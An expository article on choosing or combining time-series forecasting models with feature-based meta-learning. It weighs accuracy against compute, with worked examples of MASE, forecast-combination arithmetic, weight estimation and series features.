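# Choosing or combining time-series forecasting models with feature-based meta-learning: accuracy against compute

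## Forecasting many series with one model, a few or all

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the weekly sales of a product or the hourly load on a power grid. Forecasting a series means estimating its next values, usually from its past ones. Feature-based meta-learning is for organisations that must forecast thousands of series and have several forecasting models to choose from. It adds another model, the meta-learner, which uses features of a series to predict which forecasting models will do well on it. Features are numbers that summarise the series, such as the strength of its trend or the length of its history. The organisation can then run one forecasting model on the series, a few, or all of them with suitable weights. These options differ somewhat in accuracy and greatly in the amount of computation they need.

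Retail datasets can contain tens of thousands of series. The public Walmart data from the M5 forecasting competition have 30,490 daily sales series, and a newer set, VN1, has weekly sales for 15,053 products. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, used both to study when combining models is worth the computing cost. Firms mostly rent cloud computers and pay by use, and many refit their models whenever new data arrive.

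Suppose a firm with 30,000 products wants, every Monday, a forecast of each product's sales for the next four weeks. The four weeks are the forecast horizon, and Monday, the last point for which the firm has data, is the forecast origin. The fixed set of models the firm is prepared to use is its pool, which typically includes both simple and complex models. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving more weight to recent ones. ARIMA regresses a series on its own earlier values and errors, and a neural network can learn from all 30,000 series together. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that large benchmarks have found no model that beats the others on every dataset. If there were one, the firm could use it for every product.

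Selection means forecasting a series with a single model from the pool. Combination means averaging the forecasts of several models, with equal or unequal weights. Subset combination averages only the forecasts of the few models that the meta-learner ranks highest for that series.

### Scoring a forecast

To find out which model suits a series, the firm hides the end of its history (the holdout sample), fits each model on the earlier part (the training period), and compares the forecasts with the hidden values. In *Rolling Origin*, Svetunkov (2025) calls this a "fixed origin" evaluation when it is done once, from a single origin, the point where the forecasts start. With only one test, an unusual value in the holdout can make the worse model look better. A rolling-origin test guards against that by moving the origin along the series and repeating the comparison at each new origin, which also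 multiplies the computing.

Errors on different series need a common scale. Ten units is a trivial miss for milk and a serious one for pianos. Percentage errors are the obvious remedy, but they divide by the actual value, which may be zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, took three ordinary series, one of them monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, and found that the usual measures came out infinite or undefined. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, which divides the forecast's average error by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data. In the seasonal form that most of this literature uses:

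$$\text{MASE} = \frac{A}{Q}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|\hat{y}_{T+h}-y_{T+h}\right|, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=1}^{T-m}\left|y_{t+m}-y_t\right|$$

*A* is the forecast's average error, and *Q* is the seasonal naive method's average error on the training data. *T* is the number of training observations, *H* is the horizon, *y* is the actual value, *ŷ* is the forecast, and *m* is the number of periods in a seasonal cycle (12 for monthly data, 1 for yearly).

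In this example, quarterly sales are 20, 30, 40 and 50 in the first year and 24, 32, 46 and 54 in the second. Predicting each second-year quarter from the same quarter a year before gives errors of 4, 2, 6 and 4. Their average, 4, is the denominator of MASE. A model then forecasts 27 and 36 for the next two quarters, and actual sales are 30 and 37. Its errors, 3 and 1, average 2, so its MASE is 2/4 = 0.5 (lower is better). The seasonal naive forecasts for those two quarters, 24 and 32, have errors of 6 and 5 and score about 1.4. The naive method need not score 1 on the holdout because the denominator is its average error on past data.

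MASE also depends on the kind of data. *FFORMPP* (Talagala, Li and Kang, 2019) measured a MASE of 3.40 for an automatic ARIMA method on the M4 competition's yearly series and 0.93 on its monthly series. Yearly forecasts in M4 run six years ahead, but MASE divides their error by the average error of a naive forecast one year ahead, so a high yearly MASE is weak evidence that the method is poor.

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compares 61 methods on 100,000 series, and much of the evidence on meta-learning comes from its data. The competition's main score was the overall weighted average (OWA), which Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) discuss. OWA combines MASE with sMAPE, a percentage error that divides each absolute error by the mean of the actual and the forecast. The organisers averaged each measure over all series, divided it by the score of Naïve 2, a benchmark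 that carries the last value forward after seasonal adjustment, and took the mean of the two ratios. A method with an sMAPE of 12 against the benchmark's 15, and a MASE of 1.5 against 2, has ratios of 0.80 and 0.75 and an OWA of 0.775. If actual sales are 100, a forecast of 110 has an sMAPE of 9.5% and a forecast of 90 has one of 10.5%, so sMAPE penalises forecasts that are too high slightly less than those that are too low.

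### Rice's algorithm selection problem

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice gave the general form of the firm's question. A later survey, *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009), states it as "Which algorithm is likely to perform best for my problem?" Rice's framework has four parts, each with a counterpart in forecasting.

| Rice's framework | In forecasting |
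|---|---|
| Problems | The series to forecast, each with its horizon |
| Features | Numbers computed from each series' history |
| Algorithms | The models in the pool |
| Performance | Error on the holdout, for example MASE |

For a series *x* with features *f(x)*, the task is to find a rule *S* such that the model *S(f(x))* has the lowest error on *x*. Two series with identical features get the same model, even if different models would have suited them, so the features limit how accurate any such rule can be. The same approach can combine models if *S* returns a set of weights instead of one model's name.

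A meta-learner is a rule *S* that a computer has learned from examples. Talagala and colleagues divide the work into two phases. The offline phase happens once and starts from a reference set of real series, simulated series or both. For each series, the forecaster computes features on the training period, fits every model in the pool, forecasts the test period and records each model's MASE. The forecaster then trains the meta-learner to predict those errors, or the best model, from the features. In the online phase, the forecaster computes the features of a new series, feeds them to the meta-learner and runs the models it indicates.

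### From 99 rules to meta-learning

The first well-known selector of this kind came from human experts rather than a learning algorithm. For *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) recorded five forecasting experts, including Armstrong, thinking aloud as they forecast six series. Most of the paper's 99 rules, which draw on 18 features, came from the transcripts. A survey of 49 practitioners and academics had been less useful. When asked whether simpler models do better on very random series, 44% had no opinion, 32% agreed and 24% disagreed.

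The rules set weights on four simple methods rather than picking one. A typical rule gives more weight to the random walk, which repeats the last value, when the recent pattern of a series looks suspicious. On 90 annual economic and demographic series, the median percentage error was 13% below that of an equal-weights average one year ahead and 42% below it six years ahead. However, an analyst had to code several of the features by looking at plots and supply knowledge of the market, which isn't feasible for 30,000 products every Monday. An ordinary exponential smoothing model whose trend flattens out over time also later gave comparable accuracy once it was fitted to minimise absolute errors.

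Shah (1997), in *Model selection in univariate time-series forecasting using discriminant-analysis*, used a statistical classifier to derive the selection rule. The paper compared "aggregate selection", which uses the one best model for the whole dataset, with "individual selection", which uses a rule to choose a model for each series. On quarterly series from the first M-Competition, individual selection was more accurate than any aggregate choice, but the difference was only sometimes statistically significant. Aggregate selection is still the baseline to compare against, because it takes very little compute.

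Machine-learning researchers had been calling this kind of problem meta-learning since the 1990s, mostly for classification tasks. Li, Li and Kang, in *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023), credit Prudêncio and Ludermir with bringing the term to the choice of forecasting models in *Meta-learning approaches to selecting time series models* (2004). The 2004 paper has two case studies, one choosing between two models for stationary series and the other ranking three models on data from the M3 competition. Later studies used more models and features. By 2010 Lemke and Gabrys were working with 24 features and 15 methods, and a later neural-network selector used 127 features. The three systems that come up most often now are FFORMS, which picks one model per series; FFORMA, which weights every model in the pool; and FFORMPP, which ranks the pool and runs the top few.

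### Between the cheap end and the dear end

Talagala and colleagues place these approaches on a spectrum. At one end, a method forecasts each series with the single model predicted to be best, which takes little compute but gives low accuracy. At the other end, it runs every model in the pool and combines their forecasts, which takes a lot of compute but gives high accuracy. Ranking the models by predicted error allows choices in between, because the user can run the top two, four or eight models, depending on the compute budget.

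The compute needed for a combination is close to the sum of what its models use, but adding models improves accuracy only if they are combined sensibly. In the same authors' M4 results, the plain mean of the whole pool scored a MASE of 1.16 on monthly series, clearly worse than automatic ARIMA alone at 0.93. The pool contained a white-noise model with a MASE of 4.11, which the mean weighted equally with the others. The median of the same forecasts scored 0.95. Accuracy may also level off early. Zanotti combined up to ten machine-learning models on the retail data with simple averages and found that two or three were often enough to come near the best result. It is fair to order the options by compute, but that order does not imply that each extra model improves accuracy.

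### What one series costs

In the online phase, the cost of forecasting one series is

$$C = c_{\text{features}} + c_{\text{meta}} + \sum_{k \in R} c_k$$

where *R* is the set of models actually run and $c_k$ the cost of model *k*. Let a pool hold three models that cost 1, 10 and 100 units, let the features cost 5, and ignore the meta-learner's own cost, which is usually tiny. If the meta-learner picks the cheapest model, the series costs 5 + 1 = 6. If it picks the dearest, the series costs 105, which is more than running that model without asking. Learned weights on all three cost 5 + 111 = 116. An equal-weights average needs no features and costs 111, so for a firm that already runs everything, learned weights are nearly free. The saving from selection depends on how often the dear model wins. If it goes to one series in five and the 1-unit model gets the rest, the average cost is 25.8.

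Compute time is just as uneven in real pools. Talagala and colleagues timed their models on 100 monthly M4 series. Automatic ARIMA took 448 seconds, automatic exponential smoothing 116, a decomposition method called theta 29, and the random walk about a quarter of a second. The ten models in the monthly pool took 666 seconds in total, two thirds of it for ARIMA. Dropping the five fastest would save two seconds. The number of models is therefore a poor guide to compute time, which depends mainly on whether the one or two slowest models run. Automatic ARIMA is slow partly because it searches through many candidate lag structures, though it counts as one model.

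Computing features can also require fitting models. Several FFORMPP features, for example, are estimated parameters of exponential smoothing models. FFORMPP's published run time for monthly series is 190 seconds, which probably leaves out some or all of the fitting of the chosen models. Automatic ARIMA alone takes more than twice as long, and FFORMPP chose it as one of its four models for 89% of monthly series.

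According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), the simplest naive method forecast all 100,000 M4 series in 12 seconds on the organisers' standard hardware. The top two entries took 6 days and 32 days, or about 5 and 28 seconds a series.

The formula assumes that each series adds its own compute, which is true of what Bosch and colleagues call local models, fitted to one series at a time. A global model is trained once on the whole collection. After the firm has trained it, skipping it for half the products saves only the small amount of compute needed to forecast them. With pretrained models, already trained on other data, compute again depends on the number of series forecast, because each forecast requires its own pass through a large network.

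The offline phase takes additional compute. With the toy figures above, a reference set of 10,000 series needs 10,000 × 116 = 1.16 million units. A firm that forecasts 30,000 products every Monday makes 1.56 million forecasts in a year, so the offline phase adds about 0.74 units to each. For a firm with 200 series, it would add over 100 units to each. Adding a new model to the pool also means running it on the whole reference set and retraining the meta-learner.

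### Models run and models used

A firm may run more models than it uses in a forecast, and the gap is widest in ordinary model selection. Bosch and colleagues describe selection as a special case of combination, with all the weight on the model that had the lowest validation error. The firm has to run every model to find out which one that is. With time-series cross-validation, it runs each model several times. It removes the last few windows of data, fits each model on what remains, forecasts the next window, then moves forward and repeats the process. Five windows and three models require 15 fits, plus one more to fit the winner on the full history.

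| Procedure, for one series | Models in the forecast | Fits | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features pick the cheapest model | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Features pick the dearest model | 1 | 1 | 105 |
| Features pick the two cheapest to combine | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Equal-weights average of all | 3 | 3 | 111 |
| Learned weights on all | 3 | 3 | 116 |
| Cross-validation, cheapest model wins | 1 | 16 | 556 |
| Cross-validation, dearest model wins | 1 | 16 | 655 |

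Selecting one model by cross-validation takes five or six times as much compute as averaging all three. This difference can be hard to see in benchmarks. Bosch and colleagues list a median "marginal" training time of two seconds for model selection and one second for taking the median of all forecasts. Their pool has eleven models, several of them neural networks, so those times must cover only the extra step after the base models have run.

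*The Complexity Router* (2026), a paper on sending each series to a model that needs either little or a lot of compute, separates methods by whether they choose a model before forecasting. An ensemble must run every member at forecast time, whereas an FFORMS-type selector picks one model before any forecasts are made and so avoids the compute of running the others.

Cross-validation looks better if the firm does not repeat it every week. After using 555 units of compute to compare the models, the firm can keep the winner for months. If the 1-unit model wins, total compute drops below that of weekly averaging at the sixth forecast. If the 100-unit model wins, that takes 51 forecasts, close to a year, and the series may have changed by then. The firm can rerun a feature-based selector every Monday for 5 units, but the selector relies on how the models performed on other series that looked similar,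 while cross-validation tests them on the series the firm has to forecast.

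## Why an average of forecasts often beats a single chosen model

Averaging the forecasts of all the candidate models can be more accurate than choosing the one that did best on a series' own past. In the first M-Competition (1982), a simple average beat the individual methods across 1,001 series. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts and finds that more elaborate methods often fail to improve on equal weights. One reason is arithmetic and holds for any set of forecasts. The other is that a short history gives weak evidence about which model is best.

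### The arithmetic of averaging

Let $f_k$ be model *k*'s forecast, $w_k$ its weight and *y* the actual value. The weights sum to one, and the combined forecast is $f=\sum_k w_k f_k$. Each model's error can be split in two:

$$y-f_k=(y-f)-(f_k-f)$$

Squaring both sides, multiplying by $w_k$ and adding up over the models gives

$$\sum_k w_k(y-f_k)^2=(y-f)^2+\sum_k w_k(f_k-f)^2-2(y-f)\sum_k w_k(f_k-f)$$

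The last sum is zero, because *f* is the weighted average of the $f_k$. Rearranging what remains gives

$$(y-f)^2=\sum_k w_k(y-f_k)^2-\sum_k w_k(f_k-f)^2$$

The squared error of a combined forecast equals the weighted average of the models' squared errors, minus the weighted average of the squared differences between their forecasts and the combined one. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) contains a proof. Machine-learning researchers call the result the ambiguity decomposition and usually credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in the mid-1990s.

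Suppose actual sales are 100 and two models forecast 90 and 106. Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. The mean forecast is 98, and each model's forecast is 8 away from it, so the spread, or average squared distance from the mean forecast, is 64. The mean forecast's squared error is the average squared error minus the spread, 68 − 64 = 4. Li and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the spread, which multiplies the squared gap between each pair of forecasts by their two weights and adds up the results. Here both weights are ½, so the spread is ½ × ½ × 16² = 64.

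If the actual value is 100 and two models forecast 106 and 110, their squared errors are 36 and 100. Both forecasts are too high and their spread is only 4. Their mean, 108, has a squared error of 64, so the model that forecast 106 does better alone. The mean of several forecasts can't have a larger squared error than its members have on average, but it can easily have a larger one than the best of them. A firm that always knew which model was best would often do better to use that model.

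*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition to many other measures of error. A weaker rule holds for absolute error, which MASE uses. The combined forecast's error is never larger than the members' average error, and the two are equal when every forecast misses on the same side. In the first example, the absolute errors are 10 and 6, and the mean's error is 2. In the second, they are 6 and 10, and the mean's error is 8, which is no better than the members' average.

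The spread does not depend on the actual value, so the firm can compute it on Monday, before it knows any sales. Some meta-learners use the spread as a feature.

### What it costs to pick a winner

Suppose five models are equally good for a series, each with a true MASE of 1.00, and a short holdout measures each score with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.10. The lowest of the five measured scores will average about 0.88. With thirty such models, the lowest will average about 0.80. The winner's apparent advantage is due entirely to luck and grows with the number of models the firm tries.

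When two models really do differ, the firm will sometimes pick the worse one. The loss depends on how often that happens and on how much worse the model is. If the measured difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.10, the results are:

| True gap in MASE | Chance of picking the worse model | Average loss in MASE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42% | 0.008 |
| 0.08 | 21% | 0.017 |
| 0.20 | 2% | 0.005 |

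When two models are nearly tied, the apparent winner changes from one sample to the next, but picking the wrong one loses little accuracy. When the gap is wide, the better model is easy to identify. Selection errors do the most harm when the gap is moderate, because it is large enough to matter but too small for a short history to settle. Even when accuracy hardly changes, frequent switches of model disrupt planning and weaken users' confidence in the forecasts, as Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018) point out in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*. A firm that picks the right model still gives up the spread term, the reduction in error that averaging gains from differences among the forecasts.

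Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, tested selection on 998 monthly series from the M3 competition. They ran 12 common methods, from the random walk to automatic ARIMA, and forecast up to 18 months ahead from 61 successive origins. Their four rules chose the method with the best fit to past data, the lowest held-out error one month ahead, the lowest held-out error at the lead time being forecast, or the lowest held-out error averaged over all lead times. Choosing a method for each series worked best within groups of similar series, such as trended or seasonal ones, and when the methods' relative performance stayed stable over time. It can't help if one method dominates the dataset, and it helps little if the methods give similar forecasts. Strength of trend and seasonality are also standard features, so the result is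 mildly encouraging for feature-based selection.

### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts. Yet equal weights have matched or beaten estimated ones in many studies, even though it seems sensible to give better models more weight. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

The usual explanation is that the firm has to estimate the weights, and the estimates are noisy. Take two unbiased forecasts, and let *D* be the variance of the difference between them. If the first gets weight *w*, the error variance of the combination is

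$$v(w)=v(w^*)+D\,(w-w^*)^2$$

where *w\** is the best weight. Equal weights therefore cost $D(\tfrac12-w^*)^2$ more than the best weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that an estimated weight has a cost too. In the simplest case, where the estimate is right on average and independent of the forecasts, the extra cost is *D* times the variance of the estimate. So estimating the weight pays only if its standard deviation is smaller than the distance between *w\** and one half.

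For example, suppose the two models' error variances are 4 and 6, and the covariance of their errors is 2. Then *D* is 6 and the best weight on the first model is 2/3, which gives an error variance of 3.33. Equal weights give 3.50. If the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error variance is 3.33 + 6 × 0.04 = 3.57, which is worse than with equal weights. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the error variance is 3.39, which is better than with equal weights.

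In practice the firm usually estimates the weights and fits the models on the same data. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if each forecast is unbiased. They also simulated combining two forecasts, with 30 observations for estimating the weights and a million repetitions for each setting. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights. When one forecast was much better, they lowered it by up to about 15%. A simpler scheme weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance and ignores the correlation between errors. It raised the error variance by about 1% at worst in the first case and lowered it by nearly as much as the optimal weights did in the second, so it looks like the safer choice for short series.

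Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compared the possible gains from optimal weights with the error added by estimating those weights. With *m* forecasts and *T* past observations, estimation raises the expected squared error by at least a fraction (*m* − 1)/*T*, which is 6% for seven models and 100 observations. They then drew random sets of correlations between equally accurate forecasters, excluding negative correlations and negative optimal weights. For seven forecasters, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights on 100 observations, and about 90% were still smaller with 200. In real forecasts of US economic growth from a long-running survey of professional forecasters, simple averaging beat estimated weights out of sample for about half of 6,648 groups of three forecasters.

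The same formula gives a penalty of at least 10% for a firm with 60 months of past forecasts from seven models. Producing those forecasts means fitting seven models at 60 origins, or 420 fits for one series.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives a different explanation. In large samples, nearly all the variability in measured accuracy comes from fitting the models, and almost none comes from estimating the weights. A statistical test can then fail to distinguish two combinations that weight the same models differently. This conflicts with the account of Claeskens and colleagues, though the two deal with different situations. A large-sample result is a weak guide for a product with three years of monthly sales, where noise in the weights is hard to ignore. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also lists structural breaks in the data among the causes, since weights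 that suited the old pattern may not suit the new one.

Restricting the weights makes them more stable. If two models' errors have standard deviations of 4 and 5 and a correlation of 0.9, the optimal weights are 1.4 and −0.4. At a correlation of 0.95 they are 2 and −1, so a small error in the estimated correlation changes the weights a lot. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one has the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances before computing the weights. In this example the restricted weights are 1 and 0 at either correlation, so the firm drops the weaker model.

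*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes a method that requires even less estimation. It keeps equal weights and adjusts the average for its own recent error, for instance by adding half of the last error. If the average was 10 units too low last month, this month's forecast goes up by 5. The more general version estimates one number, regardless of how many models there are.

### Bad models and near-copies

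Equal weights are risky if the pool contains a very poor model. In the table below, actual sales are 100 and each row is a possible pool of five models.

| Pool | Forecasts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasonable models | 94, 97, 101, 103, 107 | 100.4 | 101 |
| One very poor model | 94, 97, 101, 103, 170 | 113 | 101 |
| Three near-copies | 94, 101, 107, 107, 108 | 103.4 | 107 |

The forecast of 170 moves the mean by more than 12 but doesn't change the median. It raises the spread from about 21 to 822, but it raises the average squared error more, from about 21 to 991. The average squared error now exceeds the spread by 169, which is the square of the mean's new error of 13. More disagreement among the forecasts makes the mean more accurate only if the spread rises by more than the average squared error.

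A single white-noise model harmed the mean in a similar way in Talagala and colleagues' monthly M4 results. However, Wang and colleagues cite work favouring the mean, work favouring the median, and one study that found no significant difference. Such mixed results would be expected if the better choice depends on whether the pool contains bad models. The median does well with small pools of sensible models. In M4, the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. Trimming the extreme forecasts before averaging also works well when the forecasts vary a lot.

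The median does not protect against near-copies, as the third row shows. Three versions of one model form a majority, so the median falls among their forecasts. If the firm drops two of them, say the second 107 and the 108, the mean of the remaining three forecasts is 100.7 and the median is 101, using the compute of only three models. Equal weights give a group of copies too much influence. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows, for a broad family of scores, that the best fixed weights for equally good forecasters maximise their expected disagreement.

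Elliott and Liao find that this is the worst case for averaging, given equally accurate forecasters whose errors are not negatively correlated. In one of their simulations, six of eight forecasters were almost identical, and the best combination was the average of the other two. The plain average of all eight had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 1.50 for the best possible weights, 1.61 for estimated weights and 1.53 for a search for the best subset to average. When only one of the eight was redundant, the plain average had an error of 1.16 and beat both estimated weights and the subset search.

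Several methods try to remove bad models and near-copies before combining. Wang and colleagues describe one that drops every model less accurate than Naïve 2, the M4 benchmark, and then excludes pairs with highly correlated errors. But a mediocre model may still help if its errors differ from the other models', and separate tests can miss this. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that considers accuracy and diversity together. It first removes models whose errors vary unusually widely. It then scores the remaining set by its average squared error minus a multiple of the disagreement between its members, and removes models one at a time as long as the score improves noticeably. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) scores AI forecasters in a related way, by how much worse the best possible team becomes without each one.

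### One model, some or all on 2,426 series

Kourentzes and colleagues compared selection, combination and subset combination on four datasets: 1,020 monthly M3 series, 323 US inventory series, weekly sales of 229 household and personal care products, and daily sales of 854 supermarket items. The pool had 30 versions of exponential smoothing, which differ in how they treat trend, seasonality and error. They ranked the models both by error on a 36-period validation set and by AICc, a measure of fit to past data with a penalty for extra parameters. They then forecast up to 18 periods ahead from successive starting points.

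The table gives the average absolute error divided by that of the single model AICc picks, so values below 1 are improvements. The columns show the methods used to rank and weight the models.

| Models used | AICc | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Best one | 1.000 | 1.006 |
| Best quarter | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Best half | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Automatic cut-off | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| All 30, weighted | 0.987 | 0.991 |

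The automatic cut-off, called "forecast islands", adds models in order of rank until the score worsens sharply from one to the next. It saves the user from choosing how many models to keep, and it does about as well as keeping a fixed share of the models.

Combining forecasts beat selecting a single model by only about 1–2% overall. The gain was larger on the M3 series, where weighting all 30 models by validation error beat the single model chosen by AICc by 4.5%. Giving all 30 equal weights produced errors 4% higher than that single model's, because many of the 30 did not suit the data. A common example is a pool that includes seasonal models for products without seasonal patterns. If every model in the pool is seasonal, no set of weights will help.

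One version of the subset search did well in Elliott and Liao's simulations but was 1.7% worse than the single AICc model in this study. It averaged up to 50,000 different subsets of each size and kept the one with the lowest error. With so many candidates and a short validation period, the choice probably depended a lot on chance. By contrast, Elliott and Liao's largest simulated pool had eight forecasters and 100 observations to judge them by.

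Like cross-validation, these methods don't reduce the compute needed for the models themselves. Each ranking also applies to only one series and doesn't draw on anything the firm has learned from the other 2,425.

### What a meta-learner has to beat

The median forecast needs no training, and one bad model can't change it much. To justify its offline phase, a meta-learner has to be more accurate than the median with similar compute, or nearly as accurate with much less.

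For a meta-learner that picks one model, the spread sets a high bar. If *n* models have the same error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of their mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.8, the mean of ten such models has 18% less error variance than any one of them. To match the mean, a selector has to find, for each series, a model whose error variance is 18% below the typical member's. In a pool without bad members, the median should do about as well as the mean. The formula also helps to explain why running a few models can be enough, since averaging two cuts the variance by 10% and averaging four cuts it by 15%.

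A meta-learner that weights every model needs every model's forecast, so the firm can take the median without running any more models. The learned weights are worth using only if their gain in accuracy over the median exceeds the loss from noise in the weights. A meta-learner has an advantage here over weights estimated on one series, because it learns a single rule from thousands of series and *T* is no longer limited to 60 months of one product's sales. *The Simulacrum* (2026) takes this furthest by training a neural network on simulated series that mix two standard models in known proportions, so the network has the right weights to learn from.

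Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis note in *Model combinations through revised base-rates* that ordinary selection criteria use only the series being forecast and leave out how well a model tends to do in general. They start from the model's record on other series, the base rate, and revise it with evidence from the series itself. If a model has been best on only 2% of similar series, a narrow win on 24 months of data should not count for much. A feature-based meta-learner does something close to this, with "similar" defined by the features. Its weights will help only where the features separate series that need different models, and where new series resemble the reference set.

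## Features and training data

A meta-learner trains on a table with one row for each series in the reference set. To fill a row, the forecaster holds out the last *H* observations of the series, where *H* is the forecast horizon. The forecaster then computes the features on the remaining observations and records the error of each model in the pool on the held-out ones. Building this table uses most of the compute in the offline phase.

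### Building the table

A firm with 30,000 products can use its own catalogue as the reference set. FFORMA, which weights every model in its pool, learned from earlier parts of the M4 series that it later had to forecast (Montero-Manso, *Methodology*, 2018). Talagala and colleagues kept M4 for testing and trained FFORMPP, which ranks the models in its pool, on 3,830 series from the M1 and M3 competitions and on simulated series, 10,000 for each data frequency from yearly to hourly.

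Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, point out that computing the features only on the visible part preserves the time order and avoids data leakage, which is training on information that won't be available when the forecast is due. For example, the features must not reflect a sales spike in the hidden part, because a firm forecasting on Monday won't know about next week's spike.

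Some models fail on some series, for instance on one that never changes. Montero-Manso uses the seasonal naive forecast in those cases, so that the row has no gaps. With a pool of three models, part of the table might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Series | Trend | Seasonality | Entropy | Length | MASE, seasonal naive | MASE, exponential smoothing | MASE, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
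| A | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 60 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 24 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The meta-learner learns to predict the last three columns from the others. A simple selector needs only the name of the best model in each row as its training target. Each error comes from a single forecast origin, so exponential smoothing's narrow lead on series C may well be due to chance. Over thousands of rows, these chance differences mostly cancel out.

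When the firm makes its actual forecasts, it withholds no observations, so it computes the features on the full history, which is *H* observations longer than the history used in training. This makes little difference for a ten-year monthly series, but the shortest yearly series in M4 has 13 observations, and withholding six of them in training leaves seven.

At the speeds Talagala and colleagues measured, running the ten-model monthly pool takes about 6.7 seconds per series, or about 22 hours for their monthly reference set of 12,045 series. Each series can be processed independently, so several machines can share the work.

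### What the features measure

Features need to be comparable across series with different units and lengths. In *GRATIS*, a paper on simulating series, Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019) therefore use only features that do not depend on the scale of the data and that approach a fixed value as a series gets longer. Mean sales do not qualify because they depend on scale. A standard test statistic for nonlinearity grows with the number of observations, so they divide it by that number.

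Several features start from a decomposition, which splits each observation into a smooth trend *f*, a seasonal part *s* and a remainder *e*. The strengths of trend and seasonality are

$$\text{trend}=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{\text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(f+e)}\right),\qquad \text{seasonality}=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{\text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(s+e)}\right)$$

Both run from 0 to 1. A trend strength near 1 means that nearly all the movement left after removing the seasonal pattern is trend.

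Take the quarterly sales from the MASE example, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in the first year and 24, 32, 46 and 54 in the second. The software estimates a smooth curve for the trend, but the yearly averages, 35 and 39, will do here. Subtracting them leaves −15, −5, 5 and 15 in the first year and −15, −7, 7 and 15 in the second. Averaging the two years quarter by quarter gives the seasonal part, −15, −6, 6 and 15. The remainders are then 0, 1, −1 and 0, followed by 0, −1, 1 and 0, and their variance is 0.5. The variance of trend plus remainder is 4.5 and that of season plus remainder is 131, so

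$$\text{trend}=1-\frac{0.5}{4.5}=0.89,\qquad \text{seasonality}=1-\frac{0.5}{131}=0.996$$

The trend strength is 0.89, although sales rose by only four units a year, because the formula measures the trend relative to the remainders rather than in units. If the remainders were three times as large, the trend strength would drop to 0.47 and the seasonal strength only to 0.97.

Autocorrelation measures how closely a series follows its own past. At lag *k*, with $\bar{x}$ the mean of the series,

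$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t-k}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

Meta-learners typically use $r_1$ and the sum of the first ten squared autocorrelations, calculated for both the series and its period-to-period changes. For the eight quarters above, $r_1$ is 0.13 and $r_4$, which compares each quarter with the same quarter a year before, is 0.47. $r_4$ is low for such a regular series because only four pairs of quarters lie a year apart, while the denominator adds up eight squares. Even a pattern that repeated exactly would give 0.5. Series length is therefore a useful feature, since the same value of another feature can mean different things in a short series and a long one.

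Spectral entropy measures how hard a series is to forecast. Any series is a sum of cycles of different lengths. If $p_j$ is the share of the variance due to cycle *j*, and there are *n* cycles, then on a scale from 0 to 1

$$\text{entropy}=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\log p_j$$

If four cycles have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.12 and the series is close to a pure wave. If the shares are equal, the entropy is 1, the same as for white noise, which has no pattern to forecast.

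Stability and lumpiness are calculated by cutting the series into blocks one seasonal cycle long, or ten observations long if the data have no season. Stability is the variance of the block means, so despite its name, a high value means that the level changes a lot. Lumpiness is the variance of the block variances, and it is high when the series alternates between calm and volatile stretches. The usual software first rescales the series to a variance of 1. For the eight quarters, stability is 0.05 and lumpiness is 0.005. The software returns zero for both features when a series is shorter than two blocks, so every yearly series with fewer than 20 observations gets the same values as a long, perfectly steady one.

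### What the features cost

FFORMA uses 42 features, some of which take longer to compute than others. Nine come from a single decomposition of the series, and others, such as the number of times the series crosses its median, need only a pass over the data. Five are the smoothing parameters of two exponential smoothing models, so computing them requires fitting both models to every new series. Two more need a GARCH model, which allows the size of random shocks to change over time.

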